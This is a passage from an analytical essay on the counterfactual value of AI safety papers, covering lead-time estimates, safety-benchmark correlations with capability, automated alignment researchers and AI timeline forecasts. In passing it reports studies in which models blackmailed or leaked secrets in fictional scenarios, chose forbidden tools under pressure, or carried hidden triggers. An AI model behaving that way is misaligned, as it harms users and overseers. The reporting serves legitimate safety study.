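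This would make most papers very hard to replace, but funders don't usually want to value the average paper. Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations a protein's structure would attract, using only information available before anyone started work on it. The proteins with the best prospects drew far more teams, and the most popular group of related proteins had nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important result might have a 10% chance of being found each year, which leaves only a 12% probability that nobody finds it within twenty years.

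| Chance each year that someone else publishes | Median lead time | Chance that nobody has published after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 67% |
| 3% | 23 years | 54% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 12% |
| 33% | 1.7 years | under 0.1% |

The bottom row is for a topic where many groups want the same result. Assuming a constant chance is a simplification. The chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates or as AI systems take over some of the research, and it may fall if people lose interest in the problem.

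Hindsight distorts the choice of row most, because once a method has become important, it is natural to assume that many people must have been looking for it. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that turn out to be important but didn't look it beforehand, because few people were trying to make them. This is another reason to rely on what people knew beforehand, as Hill and Stein did. A workshop report from the previous year that lists the problem among the field's priorities is good evidence of rivals. The paper's 2,000 citations don't show that it had rivals, because nobody had seen them when choosing what to work on.

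### Why published twins can mislead

Counting published twins understates replaceability mainly because scientists who could find a result independently are also likely to hear that somebody else has found it, and then they work on something else. Hill and Stein's scooped teams had already finished, so they have papers, but a team scooped halfway through usually doesn't publish one. Published twins also provide little evidence about longer delays. Bikard's filter allowed no more than a calendar year between the two papers, so it cannot detect a result that another team would have reached three years later. The filter also sacrificed coverage for accuracy, and his interviews turned up simultaneous discoveries that the data had missed.

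Periods when scientists were cut off from each other give some idea of what happens when people don't hear about each other's results. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in a study Clancy describes, found that the titles of scientific papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. His case supports leaving some probability on very long delays, although one problem tells us little about the average.

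Twins can also overstate replaceability. One of ten randomly chosen discoverers whom Bikard interviewed claimed that his idea had been stolen, and Bikard found other accusations of theft. He accepts that two teams can share credit for a discovery without having made it independently. A team that got the idea from its rival would not have produced the result alone. Some twins also differ in ways that matter to users, such as which animal they studied or how far they took the result. Bikard's method selects well-cited papers, mostly in the life sciences, so applying the pattern it finds to an ordinary machine learning paper would overestimate the number of rivals.

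Merton gives another reason not to dismiss the second paper in a pair. Scientists often overlook a published result until someone else rediscovers it, and a result that two teams announce is more likely to be noticed. If the people who needed Team A's method never heard of it, they would still need it in September, and Team B's paper would be what helped them. So the assessor should ask when the result reached its users, as well as when it first became public.

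### Writing the lead time as a distribution

Team A's lead is eight months only if Team B finishes, which the previous section made 70% likely. If Team B fails, somebody else might still take the problem up later. Suppose that in this case there is a 10% chance each year that another group publishes an equivalent method. Then there is

- a 70% chance that the lead is eight months;
- a 20% chance that it is longer than that but under ten years;
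- a 10% chance that nobody has the method within ten years.

The median lead is eight months, but the mean is about 2.3 years, even with leads capped at ten years. About four-fifths of that mean comes from the 30% of cases in which Team B fails. It would therefore be better for an assessor to find out how close Team B was to giving up, and who else might have taken over, than to spend a week finding out whether Team B would have published in August or October.

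The same calculation shows why a single number can be misleading. The most likely lead is eight months, but the average is 2.3 years, so a funder who uses the most likely lead to calculate credit will undervalue the paper.

### The papers on provable robustness

Four papers from 2017 to 2019 belong to the work on verification that Steinhardt defended: Wong and Kolter; Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang; Lecuyer and colleagues; and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. The heading "provable robustness" is as broad as "the electric telegraph", so grouping the papers under it does not show that they contain the same result. If they did, four discoveries in about two years would suggest that each had a lead of only a few months. Kolter is an author of both the first and the last paper, so the last cannot count as a rediscovery by outsiders, and Bikard's filter would reject the pair for that reason alone.

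Wong and Kolter's paper and the one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang are the best candidates for twins. They came from different teams, and Steinhardt credited both with opening the field. Both papers produced the result if it is defined as "a promising way to prove that a neural network is robust". Under that definition, the lead time of Wong and Kolter's paper depends on what the other team had when that paper came out. If the other team already had a working method, the lead is the gap between the two preprints. If it started only after reading Wong and Kolter, the assessor has to use a base rate, and a rate of 10% a year would give a median lead of between six and seven years.

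That is a large difference, and the authors could largely resolve it by checking the dates of their drafts. Until somebody asks them, even odds are a reasonable starting point. If the gap between the papers was a few months, even odds give Wong and Kolter an average lead of roughly three years, again counting anything beyond ten years as ten. This estimate is rough, and the authors' answer could change it a lot in either direction.

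The same email would change little for Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. If their paper had never appeared, Wong and Kolter's still would have, so their lead on the shared result is zero even if they worked independently. Their paper's remaining value comes from what their method can do that the other cannot, and from any researchers who took up the problem because two approaches looked more promising than one. The lead time for each of these needs a separate estimate.

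The papers by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter came later in this line of work, so the assessor should first check whether either built on an earlier method. If Cohen's team improved a method from another paper, its success is weak evidence of how soon anyone else would have found the original. The improvement still has its own lead time, which is probably shorter because more groups were interested in the problem by then.

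The most relevant expert estimate for work of this kind in 2019 is Steinhardt's guess that papers similar to Hendrycks's would probably have come out within three years. Three years is the upper end of that guess, so using it as the lead time would overstate a paper's impact. If "probably" means 70%, the annual chance is about 33%, the median lead time is 21 months, and the average is about two and a half years. Cohen's paper dates from the same year and covers a neighbouring topic, so 21 months is a reasonable first estimate for it too. The estimate for Lecuyer and colleagues' paper should be somewhat longer, because they published when the field was younger and fewer groups could have produced the same result.

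## Results that larger models or automated researchers would deliver

Larger models and automated researchers, as well as other research teams, could produce a result similar to a paper's. Suppose a paper presents a training method that stops language models from repeating popular myths, and no other group is working on the problem. If next year's larger models avoid the same myths without special training, the paper's lead time is still only about a year. An AI system that does research might also find the method if asked to look for one. An assessor who counts only human rivals will set the lead time too high.

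### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. They use the word to mean passing off capability gains as safety progress. The idea came from Dan Hendrycks, whose robustness papers Riedel and Steinhardt had argued over.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, which cover things like school maths, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, and then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weights under which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum

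capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z₁ is its rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounts for 71% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one of the benchmarks usually does well on the others.

For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking on that benchmark, where a higher score always means safer, with their ranking by capability score. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is +1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For comparison, they note that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82. They treat anything below 0.40 as low.

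| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 0.20 |
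| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that an algorithm searches for | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. QuALITY is included because researchers use it in experiments on supervising systems that have more information than their supervisors, but it behaves like any other reading comprehension test.

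A topic's name is a poor guide to how strongly its benchmarks correlate with ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and PGD, an attack that makes tiny calculated changes to a picture, both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but ImageNet-A correlates with accuracy at 0.98 and PGD at −0.42. The correlation also depends on the formula used. In language models, the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlates with accuracy at 0.96, while the calibration error in the table correlates at 0.20.

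The paper is also relevant to the test of common corruptions that started the argument about Riedel and Deibel's database. According to Ren and colleagues, early work on corruptions included measures that controlled for general capability, but later work moved towards measures that don't. If so, larger models would automatically do better on many of the later measures but not on the original paper's, and an assessor who looked only at the later papers would underrate the first one.

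### From a correlation to a lead time

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers move away from problems that larger models are likely to solve. This is reasonable advice for a funder using the discount, but a correlation doesn't show how many years ahead a method puts us. Suppose the myth-avoiding method raises a model's score from 60 to 70, and each year's new models gain five points without it. The method is then two years ahead. If new models gain only half a point a year, it is twenty years ahead. The Spearman correlation could be 0.81 in both cases, because it depends only on how the models rank, not on how far apart their scores are. Scores that rise steadily may also level off well short of what a safe system needs.

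It is also hard to tell why safety scores rise with model size. The developers who train the largest models probably also spend the most on safety training, so published safety methods could explain part of the rise. Slight evidence for this is that the correlation is weaker for models without chat training (0.64 on MT-Bench and 0.70 on TruthfulQA) than for chat models (0.79 and 0.81). If safety now improves with scale because of an earlier paper, an assessor who marks that paper down for the correlation makes the same mistake as one who marks down the first verification papers because verification is now a busy field. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that new techniques be judged by how far they tie safety to scale.

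A low correlation does not make a paper hard to replace either, because another team may be about to publish the same thing. Nor does it mean that the benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out. They left out hidden triggers and other areas because these had no well-established benchmarks, so their study does not help with Team A's method.

The models are also old. All 26 date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest was Mixtral 8x22B. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran similar comparisons on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of their benchmarks, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether the agent acted unsafely. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that the model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. The second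 correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any correlation from a couple of dozen models.

Models' knowledge and conduct seem to change differently as capability grows. Wang and colleagues also put models into fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The more capable models behaved slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models that shrank to −0.16 among 40. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a safe tool that always fails and a forbidden tool that works, then increases the pressure to finish the task. The correlation between general capability and safe choices was only about 0.10. Ren and colleagues had already suggested distinguishing what models know about ethics from what they tend to do, although they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring. On this evidence,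 general progress is likely to deliver the results of a paper that helps models recognise bad actions, but there is little reason to expect the same for a paper that makes models less inclined to take them.

### Automated researchers on problems with a score

Papers on model behavior may still be replaceable, because AI agents can now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

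For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score on three to five public benchmarks, shared the result with the others, and tried again. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and methods that clearly damaged general ability didn't count. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

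For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The humans submitted one idea each time and could not improve it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards. For this reason, Anthropic sees the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labour, with agents finding promising methods and humans refining them. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best of those proposals at 20%.

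The cost of automated research affects how replaceable a paper is. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost just under $1,000, not counting the graphics processors, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Two other studies also automated safety research. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton described an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. All three studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do research.

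### Automated researchers on open questions

Other researchers got a very different result from the same model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. The original authors graded the agent's two papers on the conference's scale of 1 to 6 and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

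The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their opening hypotheses resembled the original authors', but their later judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. They tested ideas on small or artificial data sets and dropped them too soon, and one concluded from a few failed attempts that no solution could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers found many of the faults that humans later identified, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unused.

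Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found much the same problems, but they plan more runs with newer models, so the finding may not last long.

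Since Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the task. Chen's agents could try something, get a numerical score and keep what worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge whether a finding was worth having. An earlier version of Chen's report, on Anthropic's blog, was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title reflects this limit by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized".

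Automated results are also harder to trust when research has no clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither humans nor agents notice, so that people wrongly believe they have made a system safe. An agent's apparent solution therefore doesn't end a human paper's lead time until somebody has good reason to trust it.

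### What automation does to lead times

Suppose a new paper has a clearly scored result, and there is a 10% chance each year that another human team would publish it. The paper's average lead is about 6.2 years, counting any lead longer than ten years as ten. If agents will be able to reproduce any result of this kind two years from now, and somebody will ask them to, the average lead falls to 1.8 years. Under the discount with a ten-year horizon, a paper worth 100 points before discounting would then be worth 18 points instead of 62.

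Older papers lose much less of their lead. If a paper came out eight years before agents could have reproduced it, the same calculation gives an average lead of 5.4 years instead of 6.2. Automation is therefore a weak reason to mark down the robustness papers of 2018 and 2019, but a strong reason for a funder to hesitate over a 2027 grant for improving scores on a well-known benchmark.

The two-year cap depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will ask the question. Agents make a result easier to get, but a person still has to want it and know how to measure it. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely. If nobody has noticed a failure, or it is too rare to show up in tests, agents have no score to improve and the cap doesn't apply.

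### Whether early work sets the agents' agenda

One defence of early safety papers is that they determine what agents will work on, even if agents could reproduce their methods in a weekend. Somebody had to notice that models flatter their users, name the behaviour and build a test for it before an agent could reduce it. On this view, an early paper should get some credit for all the automated work that follows.

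Chen's study provides decent support for the value of tests. Public benchmarks defined the goal for all ten failures. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so a second or third test of the same failure is worth much more than a second copy of a method. The human reviewers in Kirgis's study objected strongly to the agents' choice of data, which suggests that agents are still bad at deciding what to measure on.

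The evidence is mixed on how much human ideas help the agents. They stayed close to published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. But 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. Relying on published work can also hold agents back. On power seeking, they did much better in simulated conversations when a judge rejected methods that weren't new enough, although the same rule made results worse on sycophancy.

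Neither experiment shows how much credit one early paper deserves. All the runs in the comparison of starting ideas had access to the same literature. The test without a survey removed the whole survey rather than a single paper, and Opus 4.8 had presumably learned much of the literature in training anyway. The relevant comparison is between agents with the full literature and agents with everything except that paper. If the paper's method has five close alternatives, the agents would probably start from one of those and reach similar results. If the paper contains the only test of a failure, they might not work on that failure.

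The argument therefore supports credit for defining and measuring problems more than for early work in general. Even that credit is limited to how much sooner the work happened, since other people would eventually have noticed that chatbots flatter their users. Agents may also learn to build tests themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest future research on a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark. If it works, even the first test set for a problem will be easier to replace.

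Many papers contain both a method and a test, and an assessor should value them separately. Suppose Team A also published 200 models with planted triggers so that others could check their own methods. Agents could score their attempts on that collection and soon match Team A's method, which Team B was going to publish in September anyway. If nobody else would have built the collection, it could be worth far more than the eight months gained on the method.

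## Working out the value of having a result sooner

The discount rule, V × L / H, needs a value for the horizon H, and the ten years in the earlier examples were only an assumption. A small probability model can replace that assumption with forecasts of when developers will need the result, which funders can look up.

### A model with one deadline

The model is only an illustration and isn't meant to value a real paper precisely. Suppose developers take *a* years (the adoption lag) to put Team A's method for finding hidden triggers into use. Without the paper, they would have an equivalent method in use after *a* + *L* years. They need the method on some unknown date *T*.

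The paper matters only if T falls between a and a + L. If T comes before a, the method is too late even with the paper. If T comes after a + L, developers have a method either way.

Now suppose that T, if it hasn't come yet, has the same chance of coming every year, and that its median is m years away. The probability that it is still to come after t years is 2^(−t/m), so

chance that the paper matters = 2^(−a/m) − 2^(−(a + L)/m).

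For a creation, L is infinite and the last term disappears, which leaves 2^(−a/m). Dividing one by the other gives the value of a lead as a share of the value of creation:

share = 1 − 2^(−L/m).

The adoption lag cancels out of the share. With m = 4 years and a lead of half a year, the share is 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8%.

| Lead time | m = 4 years | m = 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 8% | 1.5% |
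| Three years | 41% | 8.6% |
| Never otherwise | 100% | 100% |

The old rule, V × L / H, follows from assuming that T is equally likely to fall on any day in the next H years. For short leads it agrees with this one if H is about 1.44 times m, so a ten-year horizon corresponds to a median of about seven years.

Lead times are uncertain too. Take a paper with a 70% chance of a half-year lead, a 20% chance of a three-year lead and a 10% chance that nobody else would ever produce the result. With m = 4 its expected share is

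0.7 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 40.5% + 0.1 × 100% = 24%.

With m = 23, the same calculation gives 13%. The "never" case accounts for about 42% of the total when the deadline is near and 78% when it is distant, although its probability is only one in ten.

The advice to check first whether a rival might have given up, and only then which month it would have published, matters most when the deadline is distant. With m = 23, raising the chance of "never" from 10% to 15%, at the expense of the half-year case, adds about 5 percentage points to the paper's share, while doubling the half-year lead to a year adds only 1. With m = 4, each change adds about 5 points.

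### Near deadlines

Nearer deadlines make speed-ups worth more relative to creations. If developers need a method next year, getting it three years late is almost as bad as never getting it. If they need it in forty years, a three-year delay will probably do no harm, but they would still lack a method that never arrived.

The share can mislead, however, because a near deadline also makes it more likely that the method arrives too late to help at all. With an adoption lag of two years, the chance that Team A's method is in use before T is 94% for m = 23, 71% for m = 4 and 25% for m = 1. The chance that a half-year lead makes the difference is 1.4%, 5.9% and 7.3% respectively. When the median falls from four years to one, the share of a half-year lead rises from 8% to 29%, but the lead's value hardly changes. The share rises mostly because creating the method is worth less. A funder can use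 the share alone to compare two papers with the same adoption lag, but needs the full formula to compare a paper with something that developers could use next month.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, makes a similar allowance in *Broad Timelines*. He reckons that a book with a one-in-five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value. With Ord's median, the model gives the same 20% discount for a project that takes about three and a half years.

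### Which event, and when

"AI timelines" can refer to several events, so the first step is to define T. Ord uses the point when AI dramatically changes civilisation, because most plans need to have their effect before then. Other results have different deadlines. For example, Team A's method may be most needed when companies hand AI research over to AI systems, because a system with a hidden trigger could pass the trigger on to its successors.

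The shortest current forecast concerns that event. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

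The long end of the range comes from an expert panel surveyed in April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. The value m = 23 comes from that year. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would push the median towards the late 2050s.

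Small changes in the wording of a forecasting question can matter more than the choice of expert. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers who answered in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the two answers are 56 years apart, but thinks definitions and wording may explain part of the gap.

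The table gives each forecast's value for m, counted from the start of 2027, and what it implies for a half-year lead and for the paper with mixed leads.

| Event | Source | Median | m | Half-year lead | Mixed leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | about 1 | 29% | 48% |
| AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the pace of science | Ord | 2038 | 11 | 3.1% | 16% |
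| Machines better and cheaper at every task | Portfolio | 2042 | 15 | 2.3% | 14% |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 23 | 1.5% | 13% |
| All occupations automated | Portfolio | 2098 | 71 | 0.5% | 11% |

Disagreement about distant dates hardly matters here. Moving the median from 2038 to 2098 lowers the paper's share only from 16% to 11%, because most of its value comes from the "never" case. Moving it from 2038 to 2027, however, triples the share.

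Unfortunately, the near dates are also the ones that keep changing. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher later moved from about 2030 to 2027, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a November report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

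There are good reasons not to adopt m = 1 based on that report. Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

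Recent forecasting records count against the long end. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These near-term predictions can't settle a question about 2050, but they are a reason not to plan on m = 23 alone. For Team A's method, a range of one to four years seems reasonable for now.

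A funder who can't choose between forecasts should calculate the paper's value under each one and average the results, rather than average the forecasts themselves. With equal weight on m = 4 and m = 23, and ignoring the adoption lag, the paper with mixed leads is worth 18% of a creation. Averaging the two medians to 13.5 years first gives 15%, which is too low because it gives too little weight to a near deadline.

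The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also only roughly right. Ord thinks timelines should have a peak in the near future and a very long tail. His example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was four years away, with a 28% chance of it happening in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A constant yearly chance with the same median gives about 39%, 31%, 15% and 15%. The constant-chance model therefore overstates the value of a short lead that falls within the next two or three years, and understates the chance that there will be plenty of time.

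If companies paused the training of more capable AI systems for a year, a deadline tied to such systems would be very unlikely to fall in that year, so a lead that began and ended within the pause would be worth almost nothing. For anyone who funds quick wins and also campaigns for a pause, a successful campaign could therefore remove most of the value of those wins.

### What the model omits

An earlier result lets follow-up work start earlier. Suppose another team plans to build a tool that repairs models with hidden triggers, but can't begin until somebody has a way to find the triggers. Team A's eight-month lead then brings the repair tool forward too, and Team A deserves some credit for that. If the repair team would have spent those months on preparations it needed anyway, the tool arrives little or no sooner.

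Decay makes a lead worth a larger share of a creation. A method that works on today's models may fail on later ones, so its value can disappear before T. Suppose changes in how companies build models make every version of the method obsolete, including Team B's, with a half-life of d years. The share for a lead of L becomes 1 − 2^(−L/m − L/d). With m = 23 and d = 4, a half-year lead is worth 9.7% of a creation, compared with 1.5% without decay.

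The creation keeps only 15% of its original value once the method can go out of date. The half-year lead loses very little, because the method has little time to go out of date in those six months. The lead is still worth 1.4% of a creation that never goes out of date. An assessor who credits a hard-to-replace paper with decades of usefulness should check whether anybody will still be building the kind of system it describes.

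Developers may also never adopt the method. If they are equally likely to ignore Team A's version and Team B's, the lead and the creation lose the same fraction of their value, so the lead is still worth the same share of the creation. If one team is more likely to persuade them, that difference can matter more than the lead. Suppose Team A has a 50% chance of persuading developers to use its method, Team B would have had a 30% chance, and Team B's paper adds nothing once Team A's is out. With m = 4 and a half-year lead, Team A's paper is worth 45% of a creation with the same chance of adoption, compared with 8% when the two teams are equally persuasive. Engineering, documentation and contacts inside companies may therefore account for most of a paper's counterfactual impact, even when its central idea was about to appear elsewhere.

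Finally, the model has a single deadline, but developers may get some benefit from a method every month, for instance by catching triggers in models they already sell. The old rule, V × L / H, is better for benefits of that kind, with H as the number of years they would last.

### Moving one result and moving everything

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Ord, shows that the value of bringing work forward depends on what moves with it. Ord imagines advancing all progress by a year, including science, the economy and moral norms, so that humanity's quality of life follows the same curve a year earlier. The curve has mostly risen, so most years would be better than they otherwise would have been. But the curve must end some day, and whether the gain lasts depends on whether that end also comes a year earlier.

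Suppose humanity has ten years left and quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If the end comes on a fixed date, as with an asteroid impact, advancing progress by a year removes the year worth 1 and adds a year worth 11, so the total rises to 65. If progress itself causes the end, for example through a technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier. Humanity still skips the year worth 1 but gains no extra year, so the total falls to 54.

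Ord argues that whether advancing progress is good or bad depends on what eventually ends humanity, which historical evidence about rising living standards can't settle. Progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but he replies that natural extinction risk is small, while progress appears to create larger risks. Economists can still justify advancing progress by assuming that people value the present more than the future. Ord finds this troubling because it amounts to taking from later generations to benefit earlier ones.

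The lead-time model doesn't rely on impatience either. An earlier method is worth more only because it may be in time for T. But the model holds T fixed while the method moves, and T itself depends on AI progress, because capable systems create the need for Team A's method. If all AI research moved forward by a year, the method and the need for it would both arrive a year earlier, and the extra lead would be worth nothing. The lead that matters is the safety result's lead over the capabilities that make it necessary. Ord calls moving some kinds of progress ahead of others "differential progress" and is open to it, so his argument is compatible with crediting a safety paper for its lead. He adds that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, advancing the remaining parts is probably worse still. A safety paper that also speeds up capabilities brings T closer, which reduces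 its lead or even makes its impact negative.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines the value of an action as the area between the future's original curve and the altered one. In the invented example, changing the curve's end date can easily matter more than shifting the curve sideways by a year. A paper with even a small chance of preventing an early end therefore gets its value from that chance, not from a general benefit of having research sooner.

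### Early work on a distant risk

Ord discussed the timing of safety work ten years earlier in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that AI was not the biggest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that policy work would have been more useful. Mainstream AI research might also have done the work anyway. Ord considered it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

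The model includes only the last of these losses, through the lead time, while the others lower V. If there is a 30% chance that Team A's problem will still be the important one at T, the paper's expected value falls by 70%, whether its lead is eight months or permanent. Assessors tend to forget this when they praise a paper for being irreplaceable, even though it may have no rivals because its problem is unlikely to matter.

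The essay and the model agree on replaceable work. Ord used surveys that gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 according to leading researchers. The median was therefore 26 to 36 years away in 2014, which makes having a result half a year sooner worth only about 1% as much as creating one that would not otherwise exist, so a funder would have lost very little by waiting.

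Other effects favour acting early. Changing a field's direction, improving people's skills and attracting new people all bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner, and Ord thought that early work of this kind could plausibly be worth ten times as much as later work. He also mentioned serial depth, the need for some research to go through stages that can't overlap, but he was least certain about that effect. He accepted early technical research mainly where it served these purposes, for instance by giving a subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. Steinhardt defended the first verification papers on similar grounds.

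Two readers of the Global Priorities Project essay disagreed about whether early workers deserve extra credit simply for being early. One suggested that early workers do a larger fraction of the total work. The other replied that they also take the easy problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the effects cancel out unless the amount of later work depends on what people have already done. By that reasoning, an early paper deserves credit for more than producing its result sooner only if it makes the subject grow.

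The 2014 essay recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, with more specific research in later decades. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the period meant for that specific research will have lasted about three years, which is very little time for research with several stages. Ord now puts more emphasis on uncertainty. *Broad Timelines* gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and recommends hedging against early arrival, but warns that people already working on AI may be betting on it too heavily. In an interview summarised by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still prefers a balanced portfolio. A funder of papers who followed this approach would pay for some speed-ups that could matter within a year or two, and for some work that nobody else would do even in thirty years.

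## Measuring how neglected a topic is

A funder who sets money aside for work that nobody else would do has to find topics that others neglect. The usual tool is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which grew into the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, wrote a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it.

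### Three ratios

The quantitative version splits the good that an extra dollar does into three parts that are easier to estimate separately:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness, where

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

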